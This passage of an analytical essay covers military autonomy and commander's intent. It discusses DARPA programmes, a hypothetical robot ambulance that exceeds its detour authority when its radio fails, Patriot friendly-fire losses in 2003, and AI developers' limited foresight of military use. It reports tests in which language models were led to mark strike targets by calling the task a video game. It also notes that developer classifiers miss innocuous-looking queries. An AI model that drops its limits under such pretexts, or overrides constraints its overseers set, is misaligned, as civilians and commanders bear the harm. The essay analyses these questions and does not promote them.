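DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is running a related programme called CODORD, which puts obligations and permissions into formal logic. In one use DARPA describes, a compliance officer receives an answer with a proof in ordinary language that cites the relevant regulations. The agency thinks this could help convey commander's intent. A proof would show the commander that a plan follows from the rules in the machine, but she would still have to check that those are the rules she meant.

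### What DARPA set out to measure

Two other DARPA programmes deal with whose judgement a machine should follow. DARPA (2022) announced In the Moment to build algorithms for hard decisions on which experts disagree, beginning with battlefield triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first. Triage has no agreed rules to test an algorithm against, as self-driving cars have with traffic rules. In a release carried by SpaceWar as *Developing algorithms that make decisions aligned with human experts*, the programme's manager, Matt Turek, said that fixed values for risk wouldn't work either because "combat situations evolve rapidly, and commander's intent changes from scenario to scenario." A developer therefore can't set *V* and *ε* in the formula once for every mission.

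The programme therefore measures how similar algorithms are to trusted people. One group of contractors identifies the attributes that shape those people's decisions, another builds algorithms with matching attributes, and a third runs the evaluation. Turek (2024) describes the goal as a numerical alignment score that would help people decide how far to trust an algorithm. He defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm.

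Published results are encouraging but come from a participant, Kitware. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the company's algorithms matched human decision-makers on several attributes in the first phase, did better than baseline models and earned higher trust ratings. The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the matching, because people can be willing to delegate to a system that doesn't deserve it. DARPA (2023) planned to move on to mass-casualty triage, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the second phase as work on cybersecurity.

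A high alignment score still wouldn't show that an algorithm follows a particular commander's intent. The Orlo commander's general attitude to risk may stay much the same for years, but her intent for the north road lasts a morning, so a drone that matched her character perfectly would still have to be told about the culvert.

The other programme, ASIMOV, is more closely related to weapons. DARPA wants a way to measure how well autonomous systems keep to "military operational values", the principles and standards that guide military personnel during operations. The agency calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work, and says recent programmes performed better when their designs explicitly included such values. Contractors are building software that generates many variations of a scenario with increasing ethical difficulty. For Orlo, it might start with tanks on an empty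 road, then add a bus, then put refugees at the culvert.

Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a two-phase, 24-month programme and compares its purpose to the scale engineers use to rate how mature a technology is. DARPA promises only a foundation for defining a benchmark, so a finished scale for rating weapons would have to come later. Its designers should probably score intent and ethics separately. A drone that refused an order to attack ambulances would score lower on following its commander but higher on following the law, and a single number could hide both results.

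### The evacuation vehicle, step by step

Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional robot ambulance that goes through all seven steps. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander gives the vehicle a spoken order to take a wounded soldier to a field hospital, stating the priorities and the end state. Its software offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one that fallen debris may block, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow.

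The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report immediately if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a deviation from the route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander with a recommendation. The vehicle repeats back the mission, the route and the main constraints, then sets off.

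Suppose the journey should take 40 minutes, so that 5 per cent is two minutes. The track is drier than expected, and the vehicle raises dust that could reveal its position. Slowing down would add 2–3 per cent, or roughly a minute. That is within the vehicle's limit, so it slows down first and reports to the commander afterwards.

The vehicle then reaches the fallen tree, where the 7 per cent detour adds 2 minutes 48 seconds and raises the risk of a breakdown. When its message about the detour doesn't get through, the vehicle queues a second one to report that it is in a radio dead zone and is going ahead. The commander's approval arrives partway through the detour.

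Even this careful order leaves gaps for a programmer to fill. It requires the vehicle to notify the commander but not to wait for permission. Hepworth and colleagues treat the 5 per cent as the limit of the vehicle's authority and call the detour "originally unapproved", yet a literal reader could say that the vehicle only had to send a message, and tried to. The order also doesn't specify whether the delays should be counted together. The slowdown and the detour could cause a combined delay of 10 per cent, or four minutes, but slowing down isn't a deviation from the route, so perhaps only the detour counts. The back-brief settled neither point, though the commander could have settled the first by asking what the vehicle would do if it got no answer.

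### Was the vehicle right to go ahead?

In the story, the tree was impassable in the time available. Waiting for an answer would have added to the delay, and was worth it only if the commander might have had a better idea, such as sending soldiers to clear the tree, or had information the vehicle lacked, such as an enemy patrol on the detour. With a casualty who needed surgery and a link that might stay down for an hour, those possibilities don't seem enough to justify stopping.

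The commander's later approval shows that the software's guess was correct, but it adds little to this argument because the decision has to be judged on the information available at the tree. If the vehicle had met a patrol on the detour, the soldier might have died, but the choice would have been just as reasonable.

The general rule behind the choice is more worrying than the choice itself. In the story, when the vehicle loses its link, its software may relax limits that the commander set. In the formula, this turns a constraint into a preference that the software can trade against mission value. It also lets an enemy loosen the vehicle's limits by jamming the radio. The opposite rule, under which the vehicle halts without a link, has a similar weakness because an enemy could stop the vehicle by jamming it, so designers have to choose which weakness to accept.

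Letting the enemy stop a machine is usually worse than letting the enemy loosen its limits if the machine is an ambulance, but the reverse is usually true of a weapon. This supports the US rule that a weapon unable to keep within its limits must stop or obtain an operator's input. Stopping can also lead to deaths, possibly in the corporal's section at Orlo. But those soldiers belong to the force that accepted the limit, whereas the people in the houses along the north road have no say in whether the drone relaxes it.

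A commander can often avoid the dilemma by deciding beforehand what the machine should do if it gets no reply. The order to the ambulance could have included: "If you can't reach me within one minute, take any covered detour that adds less than 10 per cent." The vehicle would then have gone round the tree on the commander's authority, and its software would not have had to relax a limit.

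## Whether weapon developers can foresee how their systems will be used

A commander can tell a robot ambulance what to do if its radio fails because she knows the route and the patient. Developers have to decide this years earlier, before anyone has planned the journey. The Orlo drone's developers made many such choices about two years before the battle, and each depended on a guess about how someone would use the drone.

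### Design choices as predictions

A developer who puts "tank" on a drone's list of targets assumes that commanders will want to destroy tanks and that the tanks in the search area will be the enemy's. The second assumption fails when both armies use the same Soviet-designed models, as Russia and Ukraine have done. A broader entry such as "tracked vehicle" covers more of the enemy's equipment, but it also covers some tractors and excavators, so a developer who uses it assumes that farmers and builders have left the area.

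Developers choosing training data for a drone have to guess what its camera will encounter. A drone trained on pictures of clean tanks in a desert may not recognize a muddy tank under branches. According to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, a system trained on unrepresentative data may systematically misidentify targets. If the pictures include no tractors with front loaders, for example, the drone may mistake every such tractor for a tank. More pictures would help, but someone still has to decide which places and seasons to photograph.

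Whoever sets the confidence threshold for a match assumes something about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The choice also depends on how common targets will be, which is easy to overlook.

When the radio link fails, the drone could fly home, land, keep searching, or attack something it has already found. A developer who makes it fly home probably assumes that links fail rarely and for innocent reasons, such as a hill blocking the signal. If the enemy jams the whole front, every drone will turn round soon after launch, and the enemy may be able to follow them back to the people who launched them.

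A system's default mode determines what it does when nobody intervenes. *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) describes a hypothetical command system that takes no further action against a threat unless the commander makes a decision. That default is sensible if the commander has time to think, but in a system that defends a base against a salvo of missiles, it could let most of them through.

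The operator's screen also suits some situations better than others. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a console for Patriot, an American air defence system, with green lighting for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. Colours are quick to read, which is what a crew needs under missile attack. But a crew watching a sky full of its own aircraft may also want to know how certain a classification is and what evidence supports it.

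Developers may foresee a problem and leave it in place because fixing it costs too much. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, raises the possibility that a programme can't afford reliable communications and its developers pass the risk on to the fleet.

### One detector, two commanders

Suppose tests show that the drone's software flags 95 per cent of the targets its camera sees, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. That sounds like a reliable detector. How far a commander can trust its alarms depends on *p*, the share of objects that are targets:

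share of alarms that are right = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

Here is the result for 20,000 objects in two places:

| | An armoured battle on a plain | Farm roads around a town |
|---|---|---|
| Share of objects that are targets | 10% | 0.5% |
| Targets | 2,000 | 100 |
| Other objects | 18,000 | 19,900 |
| Targets flagged | 1,900 | 95 |
| Other objects flagged | 180 | 199 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 91% | 32% |

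The detector is the same in both places. Most of its alarms around the town are false because there are so many tractors, lorries and buses for it to misidentify.

The commander on the plain has to stop an armoured brigade. The threshold suits her intent well because civilians left a week ago, so most of her false alarms are wrecks, and she has drones to spare. The commander on the farm roads wants to remove a few tanks so that people can travel safely again. If his drones attack everything the software flags, about two in three strikes will hit something other than a tank, possibly the people he is trying to protect.

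A stricter threshold would help the commander on the farm roads and hurt the one on the plain. Suppose the drones then find only 70 per cent of targets but wrongly flag just 0.05 per cent of other objects. On the farm roads, about 70 of every 80 alarms would be right. On the plain, the drones would miss 600 tanks instead of 100, which could be enough to lose the battle. The developer can't choose between the two thresholds without knowing which commander will use the drones. Letting each commander set her own threshold would help, but she would have to estimate how common targets are in a place she may know mainly from maps.

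Stumborg and colleagues compiled 565 questions for developers and commanders to ask about autonomous systems. One is whether people know the false positive rate and whether it is below a preset limit. If the limit were 2 per cent, the detector above would pass but still be unfit for the farm roads. A more useful question would be how many false alarms to expect for each real target where the weapon will be used.

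Having the drone look several times before it attacks helps less than one might expect, because a drone that misidentifies a tractor once will probably misidentify it again from the same angle.

### Patriot in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot batteries had a similar problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

Patriot fires only when an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). One of the main contractor's engineers told him that they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted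 very high risks. Patriot was for use lower in the sky, where it is much harder to tell what an object is.

Hawley says the army didn't fully grasp how much this difference mattered. Even so, when it fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergencies. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which fly too fast for people to manage every step of an interception. Hawley heard reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but none was hit, and he thinks the army came home overconfident.

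The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, examined how Patriot performed over thirty days in 2003. Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, which would suit a heavy missile attack, were a poor match for these conditions.

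Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a nearby Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The computer's criteria included an object's flight profile and its failure to answer an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. Its IFF equipment had also failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the airmen no warning.

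The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The target was a Tornado aircraft, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified it as its path changed. The battery was operating "autonomously", which in this inquiry means that it had little contact with headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and couldn't see the wider situation.

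Two days later, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery without injuring any soldiers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people time to recheck a target. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says he meant only that they should prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the jet, killing its pilot.

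The software did not do what the officer meant by his order. Commanders had been using the launchers' standby setting as a safety catch, a use its designers probably never had in mind.

Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. The rate was higher for aircraft within Patriot's range, because many sorties never went near a battery, but a weapon with an error rate close to one in 20,500 would look excellent in a test report. Yet Hawley counts only 11 engagements in all, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. As with the detector on the farm roads, a small error rate led to a large share of mistakes because there were so few real targets.

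### Separating design from training and command

In 2018, the United States cited studies of Patriot accidents as evidence that failures often come from operator error. The inquiries into the 2003 losses point to many causes, which fall roughly into three groups:

| Source of the problem | What contributed |
|---|---|
| Design | Broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles; an automatic mode that left people few points at which to influence it; IFF equipment on the Tornado that could fail without warning its crew |
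| Training | Drills that taught crews to react quickly and trust the computer; little practice at recognising false alarms or the particular threats in Iraq |
| Command and planning | Use of automatic mode in crowded skies; a battery sent into action before its communications equipment arrived; missing IFF codes; flight routes that took no account of Patriot's positions |

The official findings give little support for blaming the crew that shot down the Tornado. A US inquiry concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry found that they were fully trained, but for generic threats. British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the incident had no single cause.

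The F/A-18 case is more contentious. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he hadn't stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what their training and superiors encouraged them to do. Even so, the officer made an error. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode, though better training or a clearer display might have prevented this.

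Responsibility for the classification criteria is hard to assign to a single group. A developer who doesn't know where the army will send a weapon has good reason to write criteria that cover missiles from everywhere. By March 2003, however, the army knew it was fighting Iraq and had a good idea of which missiles Iraq owned. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should therefore have been much tighter. Broad criteria were reasonable during development, but they became a mistake when nobody narrowed them once the destination was clear.

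The automatic mode is also a mixed case. The developers supplied it and the army at first told crews not to use it, so using it in 2003 was the commanders' choice. But Hawley criticises it for being mostly all-or-nothing. If the software had offered something in between, commanders might not have needed to improvise with the launchers.

After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade batteries to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission could easily take longer than a ballistic missile's flight. The restriction protected friendly aircraft but left Patriot barely able to do the job commanders had sent it to do, though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

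### Whether anyone saw it coming

Hawley says he foresaw how Patriot would be used. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence, and he unsuccessfully urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be careful with automatic mode. After the losses, a specialist from the army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

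Hawley is the only source for that conversation, and people tend to remember their successful predictions as more exact than they were. But other evidence also suggests that the problems were foreseeable. The Defense Science Board reported that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq. This didn't surprise the board, because the system had done badly in many training exercises, but the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley adds that incidents like those of 2003 had happened in operational tests after the 1991 war.

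He thinks specialists in how people work with machines can predict very well what kinds of error an automated system will produce, but not when the errors will happen or how many there will be. By that standard, people could have foreseen that Patriot might shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode, but not that a false track, an ambiguous order and an F/A-18 in the wrong place would coincide on the same night.

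### Why developers can often see ahead

Developers can better foresee how a weapon will be used when it has a narrow job. In July 2026, the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog system, which detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims guns at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Developers of such a weapon know that its targets fly and are often small. They also know the gun's range, and they can collect pictures of the birds and aircraft most likely to be mistaken for threats. Users are unlikely to aim the weapon at lorries.

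Patriot's success against all or nearly all of the nine ballistic missiles supports this argument. Its developers understood the target well, but they, or the army, were worse at anticipating what else would be in the sky. A gun that shoots down drones could have the same problem if its own side is flying hundreds of them.

Written requirements also improve foresight, because people have to put their assumptions into words. Stumborg and colleagues phrased their list as questions that officials could easily turn into contract terms. One question is whether a system can compare the conditions expected when a long mission began with those it detects just before acting, and abort if they differ. For the Orlo drone, that might become "The drone shall break off if it detects people on the road within 200 metres of the target." A developer who has to meet that requirement will think about refugees,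 even without having heard of Orlo.

Assaad and Hepworth propose setting a system's limits of use and forecasting its risks at the planning stage, then updating the forecast during design, development and deployment. That seems right, because people know least when they make the first forecast. But a requirement can cover only what somebody thought of and was willing to pay for. Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that money and time are limited, so people will have to accept some of the risks on their list.

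### What operational testing can reveal

In operational tests, soldiers use a weapon under conditions close to those of war. These tests can reveal what people do with it, which often differs from what its designers expected. Stumborg and colleagues want testers to find the point at which a system breaks and tell its operators. They also want testers to record any conditions the weapon might face that the test didn't reproduce. That record could be as useful to a commander as the test results. For example, if she knows that nobody tested the drone on wet roads, she can take that into account when deciding whether to send it up one.

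Hawley reports that tests of newer Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met something unfamiliar. This is a good reason to include more unscripted events in testing.

Rare errors are much harder to find. Testers would need about 61,000 friendly sorties without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that Patriot would mistakenly fire at fewer than one in 20,500. That is about one and a half times as many sorties as the coalition flew in the whole war. Simulators can run that many, but a simulation includes only the failures its designers put in, so it would leave out a false track caused by radar interference unless one of them had thought of it.

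Tests also tend to come too late. According to Hawley, the Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most of the serious evaluation until a system is nearly complete. By then there is rarely time or money to redesign it, even if a test accurately reveals a problem. Specialists can give better advice once they have a prototype to try, so testing early prototypes with experienced operators would probably help developers foresee how a system will be used more than a longer test at the end would.

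### What a weapons review can reveal

A weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I gives a state a legal reason to anticipate how a weapon will be used. The reviewer checks whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, whether the weapon would cause needless suffering, and whether its users could direct it at military targets and limit its effects as the law requires. Under the usual reading of the article, the state judges the weapon by the normal use it expects at the time of the review. It need not anticipate every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

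The "normal use" of an autonomous weapon has to be described in detail. A rifle's reviewer can assume that a soldier will look at what he is shooting, but the Orlo drone's reviewer has to know what it will search for, for how long, among what other objects, and what happens when the link drops. Just Security argues that states can't meet their duty under Article 36 without examining design choices, and that lawyers should be involved from the start. Otherwise, engineers make important decisions about legal compliance without meaning to.

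A reviewer can also pass on what the developer has learned. Article 36 also covers weapons that would be unlawful only in some circumstances, so she can attach conditions to her approval. She might accept the drone for open roads that civilians have left, but require further tests before anyone uses it among farms. A commander who reads those conditions would learn something about the detector's false alarms without needing to understand the statistics.

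But a legal review tests whether a weapon is lawful, and a lawful weapon can still serve its commander badly. For example, a drone that always struck tanks just before they reached a culvert would pass. A review probably wouldn't have prevented the Patriot friendly-fire losses, because the law of war does little to protect soldiers from accidental fire by their own side.

The reviewer also relies on the state's forecast of normal use. Just Security notes that a substantial change to a system may require another legal review. Moving a system to a new area can matter just as much, even if its code stays the same. At Orlo, the share of the detector's alarms that were correct could fall from 91 per cent to 32 per cent because the battalion moved off the plain.

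### What enemies and users change

Enemies try to make a developer's predictions wrong. On the farm roads, the detector raises 95 correct alarms and 199 false ones. If the enemy puts out 300 inflatable tanks and the software flags 60 per cent of them, that adds 180 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 32 to 20 per cent. The developer can foresee that an enemy will use decoys, and can test the drone against some, but can't know how many there will be or what they will look like. Just Security accepts that no set of tests can predict every outcome, especially against an adaptable enemy or one of similar strength.

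A weapon can run into trouble in a new theatre even if the enemy does nothing clever. The Arms Control Association, an American policy group, quotes a report on Patriot's performance in Iraq that called for the system to become more mobile. During the Cold War, the US Army had expected to defend Europe, but in 2003 it was invading Iraq and needed air defences that could keep up across country. Developers who had planned well for a defensive war could still have produced a system too slow for the invasion.

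Users also find new ways to use a weapon. Loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target, usually require a person to approve the strike. Bode cites reports from 2023 and 2024 of Ukrainian forces using some that attack without human approval in the final stage of flight. This is probably because jamming can cut the link to the operator just as the munition closes in.

A developer who builds a munition that can finish its attack alone should expect somebody to let it do so, especially when the alternative is to lose the munition. The same was true of Patriot's automatic mode. In 1984 the army told crews not to use it, but they used it in combat seven years later. If a mode offers an advantage, people will probably use it at some point in the weapon's life, even if written guidance tells them not to. The standby arrangement in Iraq was much harder to predict, because commanders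 invented it in response to an accident.

### Whether faster revision can replace foresight

Developers might not need to see far ahead if they could correct their software quickly. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have kept changing their drones and jammers, so developers there have good reason to keep working on their systems after delivery. For example, an engineer who receives pictures of the enemy's decoys no longer has to guess what they look like.

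Conventional testing has difficulty keeping up with changes in enemy tactics. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reports that the US Army began a user test of one version of Patriot's software in May 2012 and finished in January 2013, after repeat tests. An enemy who changed tactics once a month would have done so about eight times in that time.

The pace of revision therefore matters, but a fast revision can invalidate earlier test results. An update that helps the Orlo drone ignore inflatable tanks might also make it ignore real ones under a tarpaulin. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether testers have considered that new data might change a system's original software enough to require retesting. If the developer sends an update every week, testers can't repeat eight months of trials each time. They can rerun a fixed set of old cases overnight, which should catch known mistakes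 but may miss new ones.

Developers also revise a system only after it first fails. That is tolerable when a drone hits an inflatable tank, but no update could help the three airmen killed in 2003. So developers need the most foresight for errors that kill people, and can rely more on later correction for errors that waste a munition. Correction also requires them to learn of the errors, and a drone that destroys itself in the attack may leave no record of what it hit.

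### What a developer can know, and when

For a purpose-built weapon, different parts of its future use become knowable at different times:

| Aspect of use | When somebody can reasonably foresee it |
|---|---|
| What the weapon can reach, and which kinds of target its users will want to hit | During design |
| That people will use any mode that gives them an advantage | During design |
| What kinds of mistake operators will make | During design in outline, and much better once there is a prototype |
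| Which objects the software confuses | During testing, for the conditions that testers reproduce |
| Which enemy weapons, friendly aircraft and civilian vehicles will be around | Once the state knows where it will send the weapon |
| How a particular enemy will try to defeat the weapon | Partly from intelligence, but often only after first use |
| What a particular commander wants to achieve | When she has a mission |

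The developer is usually the best person to foresee the first four. The fifth is mainly a matter for the armed forces, but they can act on it only if somebody has told them which of the developer's assumptions it affects. In Patriot's case, people knew what Iraq's missiles were and that many coalition aircraft would be flying, but nobody changed the criteria, the training or the operating mode before the first battery fired.

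The last two rows cover much of what makes a commander's intent specific to her operation, and a developer can prepare for them only in a general way. The makers of the Orlo drone could have expected rain, trees, tractors, refugees and jamming, because all of these are common in war. They could also have guessed that some commanders would care where a tank stopped as well as whether it burned, but they could not have guessed that this commander would care about a particular culvert.

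## Whether developers of general-purpose AI can foresee military uses

The makers of the Orlo drone knew from the start that they were building a weapon. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, trains it to read, write, reason and interpret pictures, and customers decide how to use those abilities. If an integrator built the battalion's planning software on such a model, its developer might never hear of Orlo.

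### Three things a developer might foresee

A developer might try to foresee whether armed forces will use its product, what kinds of tasks they will give it, or what a particular commander wants to achieve with it.

| What there is to foresee | Maker of the Orlo drone | Maker of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Certain from the start | Close to certain for any capable model |
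| The kind of task | Known from the requirements | Known in outline, from contracts and tests |
| A commander's purpose | Unknown until she has a mission | Unknown until then, and often afterwards too |

Developers of general-purpose AI can easily foresee military use. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense to build prototypes for the armed forces, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on documents the outlet sued to obtain. A company without a contract should still expect military users if it lets anyone download its model.

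It is harder for a developer to foresee which kinds of military task its model will be used for. The 2025 contracts mention intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, but "intelligence analysis" could mean translating a newspaper or picking out a building to bomb. A developer can learn more by testing what its model can do. Researchers at Vals AI, a US evaluation firm, gave leading models simulated drone pictures of battlefields and told them to mark any military targets. Most of the models complied. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of responses. Any of the companies could have run a similar test before release. A developer can therefore foresee tasks it never had in mind, provided someone thinks to test for them.

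The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee a commander's purpose any better than a drone maker can. But the commander can tell a language model her purpose in ordinary words, for example that she wants the tanks stopped at the culvert so that one wreck blocks the road. The developer then doesn't have to predict that purpose, and only has to build a model that handles such instructions well.

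Relying on a user's stated purpose works only if the user knows what she wants and tells the truth about it. Müller and colleagues note that people who use AI to help decide whether to go to war often can't specify beforehand what they want from it, beyond good advice or analysis. The Vals AI test showed how easily a user can mislead a model about her purpose. Some models refused to mark targets until the researchers claimed that the exercise was a video game. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 marked targets in 82 per cent of responses after that claim, up from 36 per cent.

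### What hides military use

When a developer's AI reaches the military through another company's software, that company probably knows much more than the developer about what users do each day. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the Pentagon came to use Claude widely because Anthropic agreed to integrate it with software from Palantir, a data-analytics company that already had approval for classified work.

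Even when a developer sells its model directly, most of its staff lack the clearance to see how it is used on classified networks. In its July 2026 *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the US had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He didn't know, according to The Intercept. A developer that can't find out how the military has used its model has little basis for predicting future uses.

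Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples from a particular field. This can change what the model does well and what it refuses, so the developer's earlier tests may no longer apply. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon has begun to deploy military-tuned versions of leading models. A developer who tunes a model for a customer sees the examples and learns about the task, but a customer who has downloaded an open model can tune it without the developer learning any of this.

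Military software also combines a model with other systems. The 2025 prototypes were to run inside existing platforms such as the Maven Smart System, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to 'Support US Warfighters'*. At Orlo, the planning software might query the model to find where the north road is narrowest, when a 50-tonne vehicle will reach that point, and whether a breakdown there would block the road. A haulage company could ask the same three questions, since the answers become part of an attack plan only in the planning software.

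### What reveals it

The 2025 contracts gave developers a better view of military uses than one might expect, because all four companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats to guide their work. They also agreed to hold exercises with the Pentagon to forecast their models' risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts had so far offered little evidence and tended to stress risks that suit the companies. She prefers independent assessors, which is sensible, but they would need the same briefings to make better forecasts.

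A developer can also monitor requests. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that runs only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls. The software includes classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests. OpenAI says this setup lets it independently verify that the Pentagon keeps to the agreed limits. But a classifier can use only what is in the request, so the three queries about the north road would probably pass. No classifier blocked the Vals AI researchers' requests, though OpenAI's classified service may have filters that they couldn't test.

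Developers' staff can see more of how a model is used when they work alongside the customer. A contract amendment of 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work in combatant commands and their subordinate headquarters. In a letter to Amnesty International that May, OpenAI (2026) said that embedded staff would provide oversight and help spot new risks, and that it would work with the Pentagon to correct any forbidden use. An engineer in the headquarters at Orlo could notice that the road queries were leading to an attack. But secrecy rules might stop that engineer from telling colleagues back at the company, and the job also includes helping the military use the model more effectively.

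### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon was asking AI companies to allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic's leaders worried that the military might rely on the models where they were unreliable or could endanger lives (Albergotti, 2026, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*). By then the military had reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera).

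Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up contract for classified networks unless it prohibited two uses, fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, asked the company to drop the prohibitions, and it refused. In March he designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

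The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had nevertheless used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". This makes it harder to believe that the risk was too urgent for an ordinary procedure, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon was insincere, because armed forces can't easily replace software in the middle of a war.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two lawsuits. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on the first. She found that the supply chain risk designation violated the statute and unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

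On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

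The evidence for that fear was fairly weak. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government customers, after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to send updates. It also cited the model's reported refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes. Most AI companies train their own models and can update them, so the past refusals are stronger evidence. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

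Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that insists on limits, and neither had to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

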